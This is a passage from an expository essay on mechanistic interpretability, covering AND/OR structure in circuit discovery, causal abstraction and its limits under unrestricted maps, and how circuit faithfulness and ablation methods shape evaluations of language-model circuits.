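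A number beside each cause could restore some of this information. Miller describes a measure by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, who set a cause's responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the result depends on that cause. In the AND case, N is 0, so A₁ and A₂ each score 1. In the OR case, the result depends on either one only after we remove the other, so N is 1 and each scores 1/2.

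### Why discovered circuits miss parts

Chen and colleagues use these gates to explain why automated searches for circuits often return incomplete ones. The searches test the connections between components, called edges. Most searches use noising, which means running the model on a normal text and replacing some activations with those from an altered text. If a replacement changes the output substantially, the search keeps that edge. Noising finds both inputs to an AND gate, because disrupting either one turns the gate off, but it has trouble with OR gates.

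Denoising works in the opposite direction, starting from the altered text and restoring the normal activations. Restoring either input to an OR gate switches it back on, so denoising finds both inputs. It can miss an AND gate, which stays off until both inputs are restored.

How much noising misses depends on the search method. Some methods estimate each edge's effect while all the others remain in place, so they miss both inputs to an OR gate. A greedy search removes edges permanently. It discards the first input it tests because removing it has no effect, then keeps the second, which has become essential, so the search order decides which input ends up in the circuit. Other methods learn all at once which edges to keep, under a constraint that favours small circuits. They also keep one input, and their starting values influence which.

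Chen and colleagues propose running both procedures and comparing the results. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. They tried this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, with one search method of each type. In one of their three tasks, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

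On that task, the researchers removed one or two edges leading into the same component and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Removing two AND edges had about the same effect as removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect, and removing a second ADDER edge added a lot to the effect of removing the first. These results fit the labels, but they are not fully independent evidence because the researchers had already used single replacements to sort the edges, which makes removing two edges the stronger test.

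They also removed whole circuits to see how well the rest of the model did each task. If a circuit contains every important part, the rest should do badly. For circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges, removing those found by the combined search hurt performance noticeably more than removing equally large ones found by noising alone. So noising alone had left more working parts outside the circuit.

The combined search was also more consistent. Chen and colleagues ran each search 30 times with different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For 5,000-edge circuits on the Mary task, with the method that learns all edges at once, noising alone produced about 510 more differences per pair than the combined search. With the greedy method, it produced 127 more. Some of the larger improvement may come from averaging, since the combined search averages two sets of results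 for that method, and averages tend to vary less than the numbers that go into them.

The combined circuits were mostly no better at reproducing the model's output than those from noising, and Chen and colleagues accept that their contribution is largely theoretical. The result is unsurprising because one input to an OR gate is enough to reproduce its output, so a test of reproduction can't reveal that the other input is missing.

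They compared their gates with an earlier description of the Mary circuit and found that inputs to the same OR gate almost always did the same job. Inputs to an AND gate usually did different jobs, all of which the next component needed. An account of why the model wrote "Mary" might lose little by leaving out one of two interchangeable heads. But someone who relied on that account to stop the behaviour would disable only the head it included, and the other would keep the behaviour going.

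Running both procedures can still miss a cause. In the weighted sum with a threshold of 2.5, removing A₂ leaves the label unchanged, and so does restoring A₂ when both are missing. A researcher would have to measure the score to detect A₂'s effect.

### Causes that work by absence

A component can also bring about a result by suppressing something that would have prevented it. Suppose A suppresses B, and B suppresses C:

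B = max(0, 1 − A)

C = max(0, 1 − B)

Suppose a model has components A, B and C. When A is 1, B is 0 and C is 1. When A is 0, B is 1 and C is 0. A therefore causes C by keeping B inactive. An account that lists only active components would go straight from A to C and omit B. Researchers often test a component by setting it to 0, but B is already 0 when A is 1, so that test would show no effect. To detect B's role, they would have to set B to 1 and check that C falls to 0.

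The Mary circuit includes S-inhibition heads, which help stop the model from repeating "John". An account of what favoured "Mary" might easily leave them out, but they are central to why the model wrote "Mary" rather than "John". Chen and colleagues found that the heads that copy out the answer depend on them through an AND gate.

An answer can also depend on something missing from the input. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that picks a class by default when it finds no signs of the others. The film-review program might answer "positive" whenever it finds no criticism. A highlight can't mark missing criticism, so it would have to mark some other word, which readers would take for the cause. A written account could state that the program found no criticism. Lewis counts such negative information as explanatory. In his example, a CIA man is present when a dignitary drops dead, and the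 explanation is that it was a coincidence. The listener learns that no plot led to the death.

### Do human habits of selection suit a network?

Miller argues that researchers should draw on these habits. He doesn't consider a causal chain extracted from a model and displayed on a screen to be an explanation, because most people couldn't interpret it. Answers to contrastive questions are easier for people to follow, and someone who names a foil also shows which part of the model they don't understand. These answers can also be easier to produce, because they require only the differences between two cases, not every cause.

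Jacovi and Goldberg are more wary, because readers can misread a familiar-looking chain in the same way as the module named "find". The two papers differ most sharply over persuasion. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to get people to act in some positive way. Jacovi and Goldberg consider any pursuit of convincingness an ethical problem, because users want to understand the decision, not be persuaded to accept it. But they accept foils and use them to design contrastive highlights.

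A short selection can also leave readers with a poorer understanding. In a study Miller reports, Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave people explanations of a song recommender and varied how correct and complete the explanations were. People understood the system best when the explanations were both correct and complete, though these took more effort to use. Correct but incomplete explanations were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification.

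Using foils seems well justified, because the person asking chooses the comparison and an experimenter can check the answer. Other habits for choosing causes transfer badly to models. People favor deliberate actions, but a series of multiplications and additions contains none. They also favor near causes, which would mean picking the last layer every time.

Abnormality is harder to judge. Researchers could work out what is normal for a network by running it on many inputs, and leaving out whatever never varies would make accounts much shorter. But suppose a credit model lowers the score of everyone from one district, and a bank reviews the refusals at its branch there. Every applicant has a local postcode, so the explanation would leave the postcode out. To detect its effect, the reviewers would need to compare the refused applicants with similar applicants from elsewhere, because successful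 applicants from the same district have a local postcode too.

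## When can detail be left out without making the causal account false?

Interventions, as well as human habits, can guide what to leave out of an account of a network. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to a method in which researchers propose a simple causal model, change something in it, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the two still agree. If they agree under every such change, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network, and the detail it leaves out makes no difference to its causal claims.

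### Intervene, then simplify

Call the detailed model L and the simple one H. For a neural network, L contains every activation and the rule that produces it. Two maps connect the models. The map τ (tau) turns a full set of values in L into a set of values in H, and the map ω (omega) turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. If i is an intervention, L_i is the network with that intervention in place, and Run(L_i) is the set of values it arrives at. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if

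τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω translates. On the left, somebody intervenes on the network, runs it and then simplifies the result. On the right, somebody simplifies the intervention, applies it to the simple model and runs that. Intervening and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying and then intervening.

A causal account that leaves out detail must do more than match the model's outputs to be true. The claim that one of Sun and Toneva's counting networks sorts its list implies that the network holds a sorted list somewhere. It also implies that swapping in the sorted list from another input would change the answer in a particular way, which an experimenter can test.

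Rubenstein and colleagues proposed the condition in 2017 under the name exact transformation. Two years later, Beckers and Halpern defined a stricter version called constructive abstraction, in which each variable in the simple model stands for a group of variables in the detailed one, and the groups don't overlap. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) widened the theory to suit neural networks, which often spread one quantity over many neurons. They ask when a readable algorithm is a faithful interpretation, and cite Jacovi and Goldberg for the term. They say constructive abstraction is "lossy" but still describes the original model precisely and accurately.

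### From thirteen variables to seven

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example small enough to check by hand. The simple model is their circuit of gates, where B1 compares A1 with A2, B2 compares A3 with A4, and C compares B1 with B2. The circuit outputs 1 if both pairs match or neither does. The detailed model is a neural network for the same task, with four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

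The first hidden layer computes

H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

H₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)  H₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

At most one of H₁ and H₂ is above zero, so their sum is the distance between the first two inputs, a = |x₁ − x₂|. In the same way, H₃ and H₄ add up to b = |x₃ − x₄|. The four units of the second hidden layer hold max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), a and b. The output unit adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

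Y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

The network answers 1 if Y is zero and 0 if Y is positive. The minus sign is necessary because with a plus sign, Y would be positive whenever either pair differed, and the network would wrongly answer 0 when both pairs differed.

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, there are only four cases.

| First pair | Second pair | a | b | Sum before the cut-off at zero | Y | Answer |
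|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | 1 |

To connect the two models, let each Aᵢ stand for the input xᵢ. B1 stands for H₁ and H₂ together, and is 1 if they are equal and 0 if not. B2 stands for H₃ and H₄ in the same way, and C stands for Y. The circuit has no variable for the second hidden layer, and it has seven variables in total, compared with the network's thirteen.

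The network and the circuit give the same answer before and after the following interchange intervention. On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so both models answer 0, and H₁ and H₂ are both 0. On the input (1, 0, 1, 0), the first pair differs, and H₁ and H₂ are 1 and 0. Copying these two values into the run on (1, 1, 1, 0) raises a from 0 to 1 while b stays at 1. Y falls from 0.01 to 0, and the network's answer changes to 1. The corresponding intervention on the circuit sets B1 to 0. B2 is also 0, so they match, and C changes from 0 to 1 as well.

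The table is enough to check all the other swaps of this kind too, because everything after the first hidden layer depends only on a and b. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues used code to check a larger hand-built version, whose inputs are three shapes. The network and the circuit agreed on all 81 possible inputs, all 6,561 pairings of an input with one source for a swap, and all 531,441 combinations of an input with two sources.

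### What the circuit drops

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any simplification of this kind breaks down into three operations. The first, marginalisation, removes variables and connects their causes directly to their effects. Removing the second hidden layer takes the network from thirteen variables to nine. The second operation merges variables into groups. Pairing H₁ with H₂ and H₃ with H₄ leaves seven variables. The third merges values. Each pair of hidden units could hold (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), but the circuit records only whether the two numbers are equal.

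B1 therefore no longer shows which of the two items was larger or, if the inputs can be any real numbers, by how much. The circuit also doesn't show that there is a second hidden layer, where two units hold a and b and the other two hold the differences between them. For inputs of 0 and 1, leaving out these details doesn't change what happens when someone intervenes on the comparisons.

Merging values can even make an account better. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo about a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson gives more detail than saying it pecked because the target was red, but wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet target.

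A simplified model can merge values of a cause only if the difference between them doesn't change the effects the model keeps. Suppose X is 0 or 1 and Y = X + 2, so Y is 2 or 3. If the model merges the two values of X but keeps the two values of Y separate, Y can no longer be computed from X.

The test also has to exclude some interventions. An experimenter could set H₁ and H₂ both to 1, which no input does. The circuit's map translates two equal numbers as "same", but the rest of the network adds them and behaves as if the items were 2 apart. If the second pair matches, the circuit's answer is 1 but the network's is 0. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues avoid such clashes by leaving the map undefined for internal values that no input produces. This seems reasonable for an account of what the network does in use, but it means the account isn't guaranteed to hold for a network in an artificial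 state.

### Almost right

The match becomes imperfect once the inputs can be any real numbers. If both pairs differ, the circuit answers 1. Suppose a is the larger difference. The network answers 1 only if

a − b ≤ 0.99(a + b), which is the same as a ≤ 199b

On the input (200, 0, 1, 0), a is 200 and b is 1. The sum is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, so the network outputs 0. In effect, it treats the smaller difference as zero when the larger is more than 199 times its size. A weight of −0.999 in place of −0.99 would raise this limit to 1,999. A weight of −1 would remove the limit, but the network would no longer work, because Y would be 0 whenever only one pair differed.

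Strictly speaking, the circuit is now false, but it is still a good description for most purposes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define approximate abstraction for such cases. Using it means choosing how to measure the disagreement between the models after an intervention, how often to test each intervention, and how to combine the results into one number. Their example compares a program that adds whole numbers with a simple model that adds only multiples of ten. Rounding 19 and 15 down before adding them gives 20, but rounding their sum down gives 30. The simple model is ten too low whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens in 45 of their 100 possible combinations, so its average error is 4.5.

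These choices can determine whether the circuit counts as an accurate account of the network. When the four inputs of the equality network are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the network and the circuit disagree about once in 150 draws. This low rate is weak evidence for the circuit, because two numbers drawn this way are practically never equal, and a model that always answers 1 would do just as well. The circuit fails if it is judged by its worst case instead of its average, as in a proposal by Beckers and colleagues.

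A model that matches a network less exactly can explain it better. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that follows the circuit except that it treats one pair of different items as the same. A more complicated model could include that exception and match the network perfectly. But the plain circuit helps explain the wrong answer, because it lets us say that the network misrepresented the pair as equal, whereas under the more complicated model the network made no mistake.

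### Re-carving the variables

In the hand-built network, two units handle the first pair and two others handle the second. Training rarely produces such a tidy arrangement. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the equality task, they couldn't find groups of units that matched B1 and B2. They found the circuit only after rotating the space of activations.

A small example from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues shows why rotation helps. A model has to output 1 if two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. It stores them in two internal values, turned by 20 degrees:

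y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂

y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

Each internal value mixes both inputs, so swapping y₁ alone never changes just x₁. But a researcher can rotate the pair back, replace the part that stands for x₁, rotate it again and run the rest of the model. Geiger, Harding and Icard call such a re-description a translation, which is reversible and loses no information. Information is lost afterwards, when someone groups the new variables and ignores some of them. For real networks, a method called distributed alignment search learns the rotation. It makes swaps in the rotated space, compares the network's answers with the simple model's predictions, and adjusts the rotation to bring them closer.

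Rotations are a modest kind of translation. Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe a circuit that tests how extreme a translation people would accept. Gate D1 compares A1 with A2, but no other gate uses its result. Gate D2 works out the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies it. A new variable that is 1 if D1 and D2 match always equals B2 in the ordinary circuit, so a translation can turn this strange circuit into the ordinary one. However, the translation makes the interventions strange. Setting B1 to 1 in the ordinary circuit corresponds to holding D1 at 1 and also replacing the rule for D2, so that it compares only A3 and A4. Many people would deny that a system built like this answers by making two comparisons and combining them, but the definition permits it unless something restricts the translations.

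### A map that fits any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove how much an unrestricted translation can do. Their theorem covers interventions that use values the network reaches on some input or after earlier swaps. It states that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

- Someone could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
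- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- For every possible answer, each layer has some setting of its activations that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with a unit to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task on every input.

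Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialized transformers almost certainly satisfy the second assumption, which sounds the most demanding. The proof requires activations to be exact real numbers, not the rounded ones that computers use. Sutter and colleagues accept that the third assumption can fail in theory, but cite evidence that it rarely does in language models.

The proof constructs the translation layer by layer. It first rewrites each layer's activations so that every number alone identifies the layer's whole original state. This is possible because the network can reach only countably many states, while there are uncountably many real numbers. Any number assigned to one of the algorithm's variables then contains enough information to determine that variable's value.

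A swap combines a number from one input with numbers from another. If the combination never occurs in an ordinary run, the proof can assign it to any unused state of the network. Sutter and colleagues work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap and assign the combination to a state that makes the network give that answer. The network then gives the algorithm's answer after every swap, but only because the translation already contains those answers, so the translation doesn't explain how the network reaches them.

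Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that nearly any physical object runs nearly any program under a loose enough mapping. Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also affect one another as the program's parts do. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider the new theorem a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument because it holds even when causes and effects must match.

### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

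Proving that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map on real networks. The simplest picks out individual neurons, the next rotates or reflects the activations, and the most flexible is an invertible neural network. They scored each map by how often the network's answer after a swap matched the algorithm's prediction.

One experiment tested three algorithms as accounts of a small network that solved the equality task more than 99% of the time. The first algorithm makes both comparisons, the second makes only the left one as a separate step, and the third copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step. With linear maps, the scores for the two comparison algorithms dropped sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the comparisons were no longer accessible there. With flexible maps, the scores were nearly perfect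 in every layer. A researcher who used only linear maps would have reported a location for these variables that the flexible maps did not support.

The algorithm that copies the first item scored about 50% with all three kinds of map, the same as guessing. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the maps, and take this as a sign of how contrived the maps are. But the networks failed only for this algorithm, and further experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that the hidden layers did contain the first item and that a larger map might have worked.

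They also tried an equality network with random parameters, which hadn't learned anything. The most complex map still scored over 80%.

The result was starker for language models. Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with versions from many stages of training. The model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other person's name. Flexible maps reached perfect scores on all four sizes before any training, even though only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, ever learned the task. On the largest, an eight-layer map stayed close to perfect at every stage, although the model only began to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps.

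The untrained models can't do the task, so none of them satisfies the theorem's last assumption. The experiments therefore go beyond what the theorem guarantees. A perfect score isn't evidence that a model uses an algorithm if an untrained model gets the same score.

A further test by Sutter and colleagues is more encouraging. When they trained a map on some names and tested it on others, it scored low. The map had apparently learned to produce the right answer for particular names without capturing anything in the model that distinguishes givers from receivers in general.

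### Are linear maps the answer?

Linear maps behaved better in these experiments. On the 410-million-parameter model, their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability and were nearly perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to conclude that the model stores the relevant information linearly, but admit that they can't justify this formally. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may be learning part of the task.

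A similar problem arose earlier with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's activations. A powerful probe might learn to work out the property itself, but a weak one might miss information that was there, and researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues call the new version of this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps could miss an algorithm that a network uses, but if the maps are unrestricted, a match is no evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

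Researchers still disagree about how often linear maps miss something. One study found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as strong evidence for non-linear storage. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite the same study as showing that some features need several dimensions but are still linear. They know of small networks that store sequences non-linearly, but of no large pretrained language model shown to store a causal variable that way. Most research on large models looks only for linear structure, so its failure to find non-linear storage isn't strong evidence against it.

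Restricting the maps also wouldn't leave just one explanation. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, divide any mechanistic explanation into what the algorithm is and where in the network it runs. They call an explanation "identifiable", a term from statistics, if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria. They tested for this in a setting where they could list every candidate explanation and apply the existing criteria to each. At every stage of the process, explanations that contradicted each other met the criteria.

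Several abstractions of one network can all be true. For example, the equality circuit and a shorter one that makes only the left comparison differ in how much they leave out, so both can be accepted. But if accounts that meet the criteria can't all be true, at least one of them contains a distortion that the criteria failed to exclude.

### Two inputs that always agree

An online forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes a model with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal, though only x₁ affects the output. It argues that a simple model in which x₂ produces the output still counts as a causal abstraction of the original, even though it identifies the wrong input as the cause.

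A minimal version has two hidden units, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and an output y = h₁. The permitted inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Constructive abstraction rejects the false account. If an experimenter copies h₂ from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 0), the output stays at 0, whereas the false account predicts 1. But suppose someone first translates the hidden units into

u = h₂  v = h₁ − h₂

Translating the hidden units into u and v loses no information, because h₂ = u and h₁ = u + v. The output is y = h₁ = u + v, and v is 0 on both permitted inputs. A simple causal model could therefore leave out v and treat u, the value of h₂, as the cause of the output. Setting u to 1 in the run on (0, 0) while v stays at 0 makes both hidden units equal to 1. The output becomes 1, as the false account predicts. The translation is linear, so limiting the search to linear maps would not have ruled out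 this account.

The error appears on the input (1, 0), where the model outputs 1 but the account predicts 0. One commenter proposes restricting the account to inputs where x₁ = x₂. The post's author replies that this would make the predictions correct without making the account a good explanation of the mechanism. That seems right. An account that left out x₁ and claimed only that the output equals x₂ on these inputs would be true, but "x₂ causes the output" adds a causal link that the model doesn't have.

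The example also shows a drawback of leaving the map undefined for values that no input produces. In the equality network, that rule kept a good account from being rejected because of an irrelevant test. Here, a similar restriction rules out the one test that would show that an account is false. Researchers who can run a network on any input have little reason to accept the restriction when two candidate causes always occur together.

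### Predicting new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard keep the definition despite the theorem. They accept that a system implements an algorithm whenever some translation makes the algorithm an abstraction of the system. They argue that if someone wants to control one fixed behaviour of one system, such a translation provides everything a causal explanation could offer, because it specifies how to intervene to get each result. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much.

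People who ask for an explanation have usually seen only a small sample of what the system does, and they want to know what it will do elsewhere, including after further training. They may not be able to define the task exactly. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. If the child compares the items within each pair and then compares the two results, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. A child who failed with arrows would have learned something narrower.

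On this view, a translation is useful if it helps predict cases other than those used to find it. The flexible maps that failed on new names don't meet that standard. Geiger, Harding and Icard also point to work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate causal variables in language models, then used those variables to predict how the models would handle changed versions of a task. For example, a model that checks whether a price lies between two numbers might be given prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The variables helped predict the models' behaviour on variants where other prediction methods could fail.

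Successful predictions can't remove all doubt about an account. A commenter on the forum puzzle points out that, for any finite set of tested inputs, someone could construct a model that matches the account on all of them and departs from it on the next one. Researchers therefore need some reason to expect that a network will treat new inputs like the old ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this requires knowing how the system learns, and that the right limits on translations may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between sets of tasks.

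## How can the loss be measured?

Real networks rarely match a simple account exactly, so researchers need to measure how much the account loses. The most general unit is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose part of a network can be in any of eight internal states, all equally likely. Finding out which one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An account that reports only whether the state is among the first four or the last four supplies one bit and loses two.

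Bits measure how much an account merges, but not whether the merging matters. Say the eight states come from three switches, s₁, s₂ and s₃, each 0 or 1, and the network outputs the score

4s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃

which can be any whole number from 0 to 7. Someone reads the account and then guesses the score as well as possible.

| What the account reports | Bits kept | Average error of the best guess |
|---|---|---|
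| Nothing | 0 | 2 |
| s₃ | 1 | 2 |
| s₁ | 1 | 1 |
| s₁ and s₂ | 2 | 0.5 |
| All three | 3 | 0 |

Reporting s₃ keeps as many bits as reporting s₁, but the guess is no better than with no account. If the network only has to output whether the score is at least 4, s₁ alone determines the answer, and losing the other two bits makes no difference.

Information theory handles this as a trade between rate, the number of bits the account supplies, and distortion, the average error that remains. Since "distortion" has so far meant stating a cause that isn't there, "error" will do for the second quantity. In symbols,

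R(D) = the smallest I(P; A) for which the average error is at most D

where I(P; A) is the number of bits that the account A carries about the process P. Among the accounts in the table, bringing the average error down to 1 takes one bit, and bringing it down to 0.5 takes two.

The trade-off between readability and accuracy depends on what counts as an error. Researchers have built tests that measure error as a difference in the network's answers, in its performance after some parts are removed, or in its response to an intervention.

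### Comparing the answers

The simplest test is fidelity, the share of the network's answers that an account reproduces. When the answers are numbers, researchers often use

R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − m)²

where f(x) is the network's output, g(x) is the account's prediction and m is the network's average output. A perfect match scores 1. Always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

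In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) used this score to check explanations written by language models. They trained small networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain to predict who would die within a month. In some of the data they planted a known relationship, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes 6. They then asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to explain each network and write a simple formula that reproduced its predictions. Besides computing R², they divided the planted relationship's strength in the formula by its strength in the network. They counted the relationship as recovered if it had the right direction in the formula and at least half the strength it had in the network.

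With only the weights in its prompt, Astra recovered the relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, it recovered the threshold in all three attempts but an interaction between two laboratory values in only one. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, with R² between 0.88 and 0.98.

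The two scores can differ because a formula can be right about one relationship and still predict poorly overall. In three attempts at a threshold in a 353-weight network, the strength ratio was about 0.9 every time, but R² ranged from 0.41 to 0.89. In some of the failures on larger networks, Astra had worked out how the network responded around one typical patient and extended that response in a straight line to everyone else. The slope was right around that patient, so the formula would have scored well on patients close to the typical one.

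Output agreement reveals little about the inside of a network. Astra's formulas scored just as well when the tool gave it only the network's predictions, without the weights. Liu and Yang also reordered the hidden units of two networks and flipped the signs of half of those units, which changes every weight but none of the predictions. Astra reported the same relationships at nearly the same strengths. That is the right result for an account of what the network predicts, but such an account wouldn't help someone edit a particular weight.

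The score also measures how well an account matches the network, not how well it matches the world. In networks with no planted relationship, Astra listed three to eight unexpected effects per attempt. The networks did have these effects, but they were small and came from noise in the training data. A doctor who took them for medical findings would be wrong, even though the account described the network accurately. These results come from small networks and invented patients, with three attempts on most tasks, so they may not carry over to models trained on hospital records.

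### How much performance is left?

A circuit is harder to score this way, because it is a part of the network and not a separate formula. Researchers keep the circuit and ablate everything else, which means overwriting the other activity so that it no longer carries its usual information. Then they measure how well the network still does the task and compute

recovered performance = (circuit − ablated) / (full − ablated)

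Here "full" is the undisturbed network's score and "ablated" is the score with every part overwritten. If the full network scores 3.5, the circuit 3.1 and the fully ablated network 0.5, the circuit recovers

(3.1 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.87

Without the subtraction, the result would be 3.1/3.5 = 0.89 whatever the fully ablated network scored. If that network scored 2.5, the subtraction would lower the result to 0.6, because the network would get most of the circuit's score without the circuit. The best-known figure of this kind is the 87% for the circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give its formula, which has no ablated baseline.

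*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same scale for the opposite test, removing the circuit and keeping the rest, as Chen and colleagues did. A perfect circuit scores 1 when only the circuit is kept and 0 when it is removed.

Recovered performance can't be read as the percentage of a model's behavior that a circuit explains. It can exceed 1, for instance when the circuit leaves out components that normally work against the right answer. It is also usually an average, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the full network scores 4 on one input and 2 on another, and the circuit scores 2 and 4. Both average 3, so recovered performance is 1, although the circuit is off by 2 on each input.

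Averaging in a different order changes the result but doesn't fix the problem. If the ablated score is 0, the circuit recovers 0.5 on the first input and 2 on the second, for an average of 1.25. Miller and colleagues saw the same effect on the Mary circuit, where taking percentages prompt by prompt gave substantially higher figures than dividing one average by the other. Percentages for single prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

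An average can also make an error that affects few people look small. Liu and Yang trained one network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, about 4% of the patients. A formula that left this group out could be exactly right about the other 96%. Astra found the group in all six attempts with the calculation tool, but Liu and Yang had asked it to look for groups with distorted risks.

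### The model's mistakes

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of loss by scoring circuits separately on the prompts a model gets right and those it gets wrong. The hand-built Mary circuit recovered 95.6% of GPT-2 small's average performance when the researchers set the attention heads outside it to their average activity. It chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong.

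The average barely reflects this because the model made only 884 errors in 100,000 prompts. A rule that always picked the right name would match the model's output on more than 99% of prompts but explain none of its errors.

Rarity is only part of the reason. Gemma 2, an open model from Google, got 38.4% of one set of science questions wrong, and the researchers used the whole set to find its circuit. Yet a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and 54.4% of the wrong ones. Wrong answers often win by a small margin, so a small disturbance can change them, and this accounts for part of the difference. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with equal margins, several of the gaps on science questions narrowed, but the gaps on the Mary task remained.

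They then added back 63 of the attention outputs that the Mary circuit had left out, each from one head at one place in the sentence. On new prompts, this raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

Part of the missing information was about the object being given. In "gave a bone to", the bone has no bearing on who receives it. But when the researchers replaced what the added heads had read from the object with what they would have read from "snack", the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. An account of these mistakes therefore has to include the object, although an account of how the model finds the right name can omit it without much harm.

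### What replaces the missing parts?

Ablating a part means putting something in its place, and researchers disagree about what. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the main options:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, an arbitrary value that may mean something to the network.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a chosen set of inputs.
- Resample ablation uses its value on another input, as in an interchange intervention.
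- Optimal ablation uses whichever constant harms the network's performance least.

The choice can reverse the ranking of circuits. Zhang and colleagues scored the hand-built Mary circuit and three that automatic searches found. The table gives recovered performance, where 1 means a perfect match on average.

| Mary circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
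| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

With mean ablation, the hand-built circuit scores much closer to 1 than the Edge Pruning circuit. With resampling, the Edge Pruning circuit is almost perfect and the hand-built one is the worst of the four on average. But the hand-built circuit reproduces more of the model's errors with resampling (40.6%) than with mean ablation (15.2%).

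Other recent work finds even larger differences between ablation methods. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes circuits, found by resampling, that complete code documentation. Under mean ablation, the circuits from two models scored 0.00, but one from a third model still scored 0.92. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits had a small advantage on the kind of input used to find them. This advantage appeared in every model under resampling, was not statistically significant under mean ablation, and disappeared under zero ablation.

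The result also depends on exactly what researchers ablate. In the larger models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping all the outgoing connections of the chosen components gave 35–90% accuracy under zero ablation, while keeping only the chosen connections gave at most 0.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the Mary circuit's score also changed when they ablated connections instead of whole components, or every position in the sentence instead of selected ones. The number of prompts in the average also made a difference.

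A tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues studied, whose program is fully known, shows one reason for this sensitivity. At each position in a text, the model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". This calculation requires information about each character's position, which is the same for every text of the same length. Resampling replaces that information with an identical copy, so the connection that carries it looks unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection looks essential. Both results are correct, because resampling only detects information that varies between texts.

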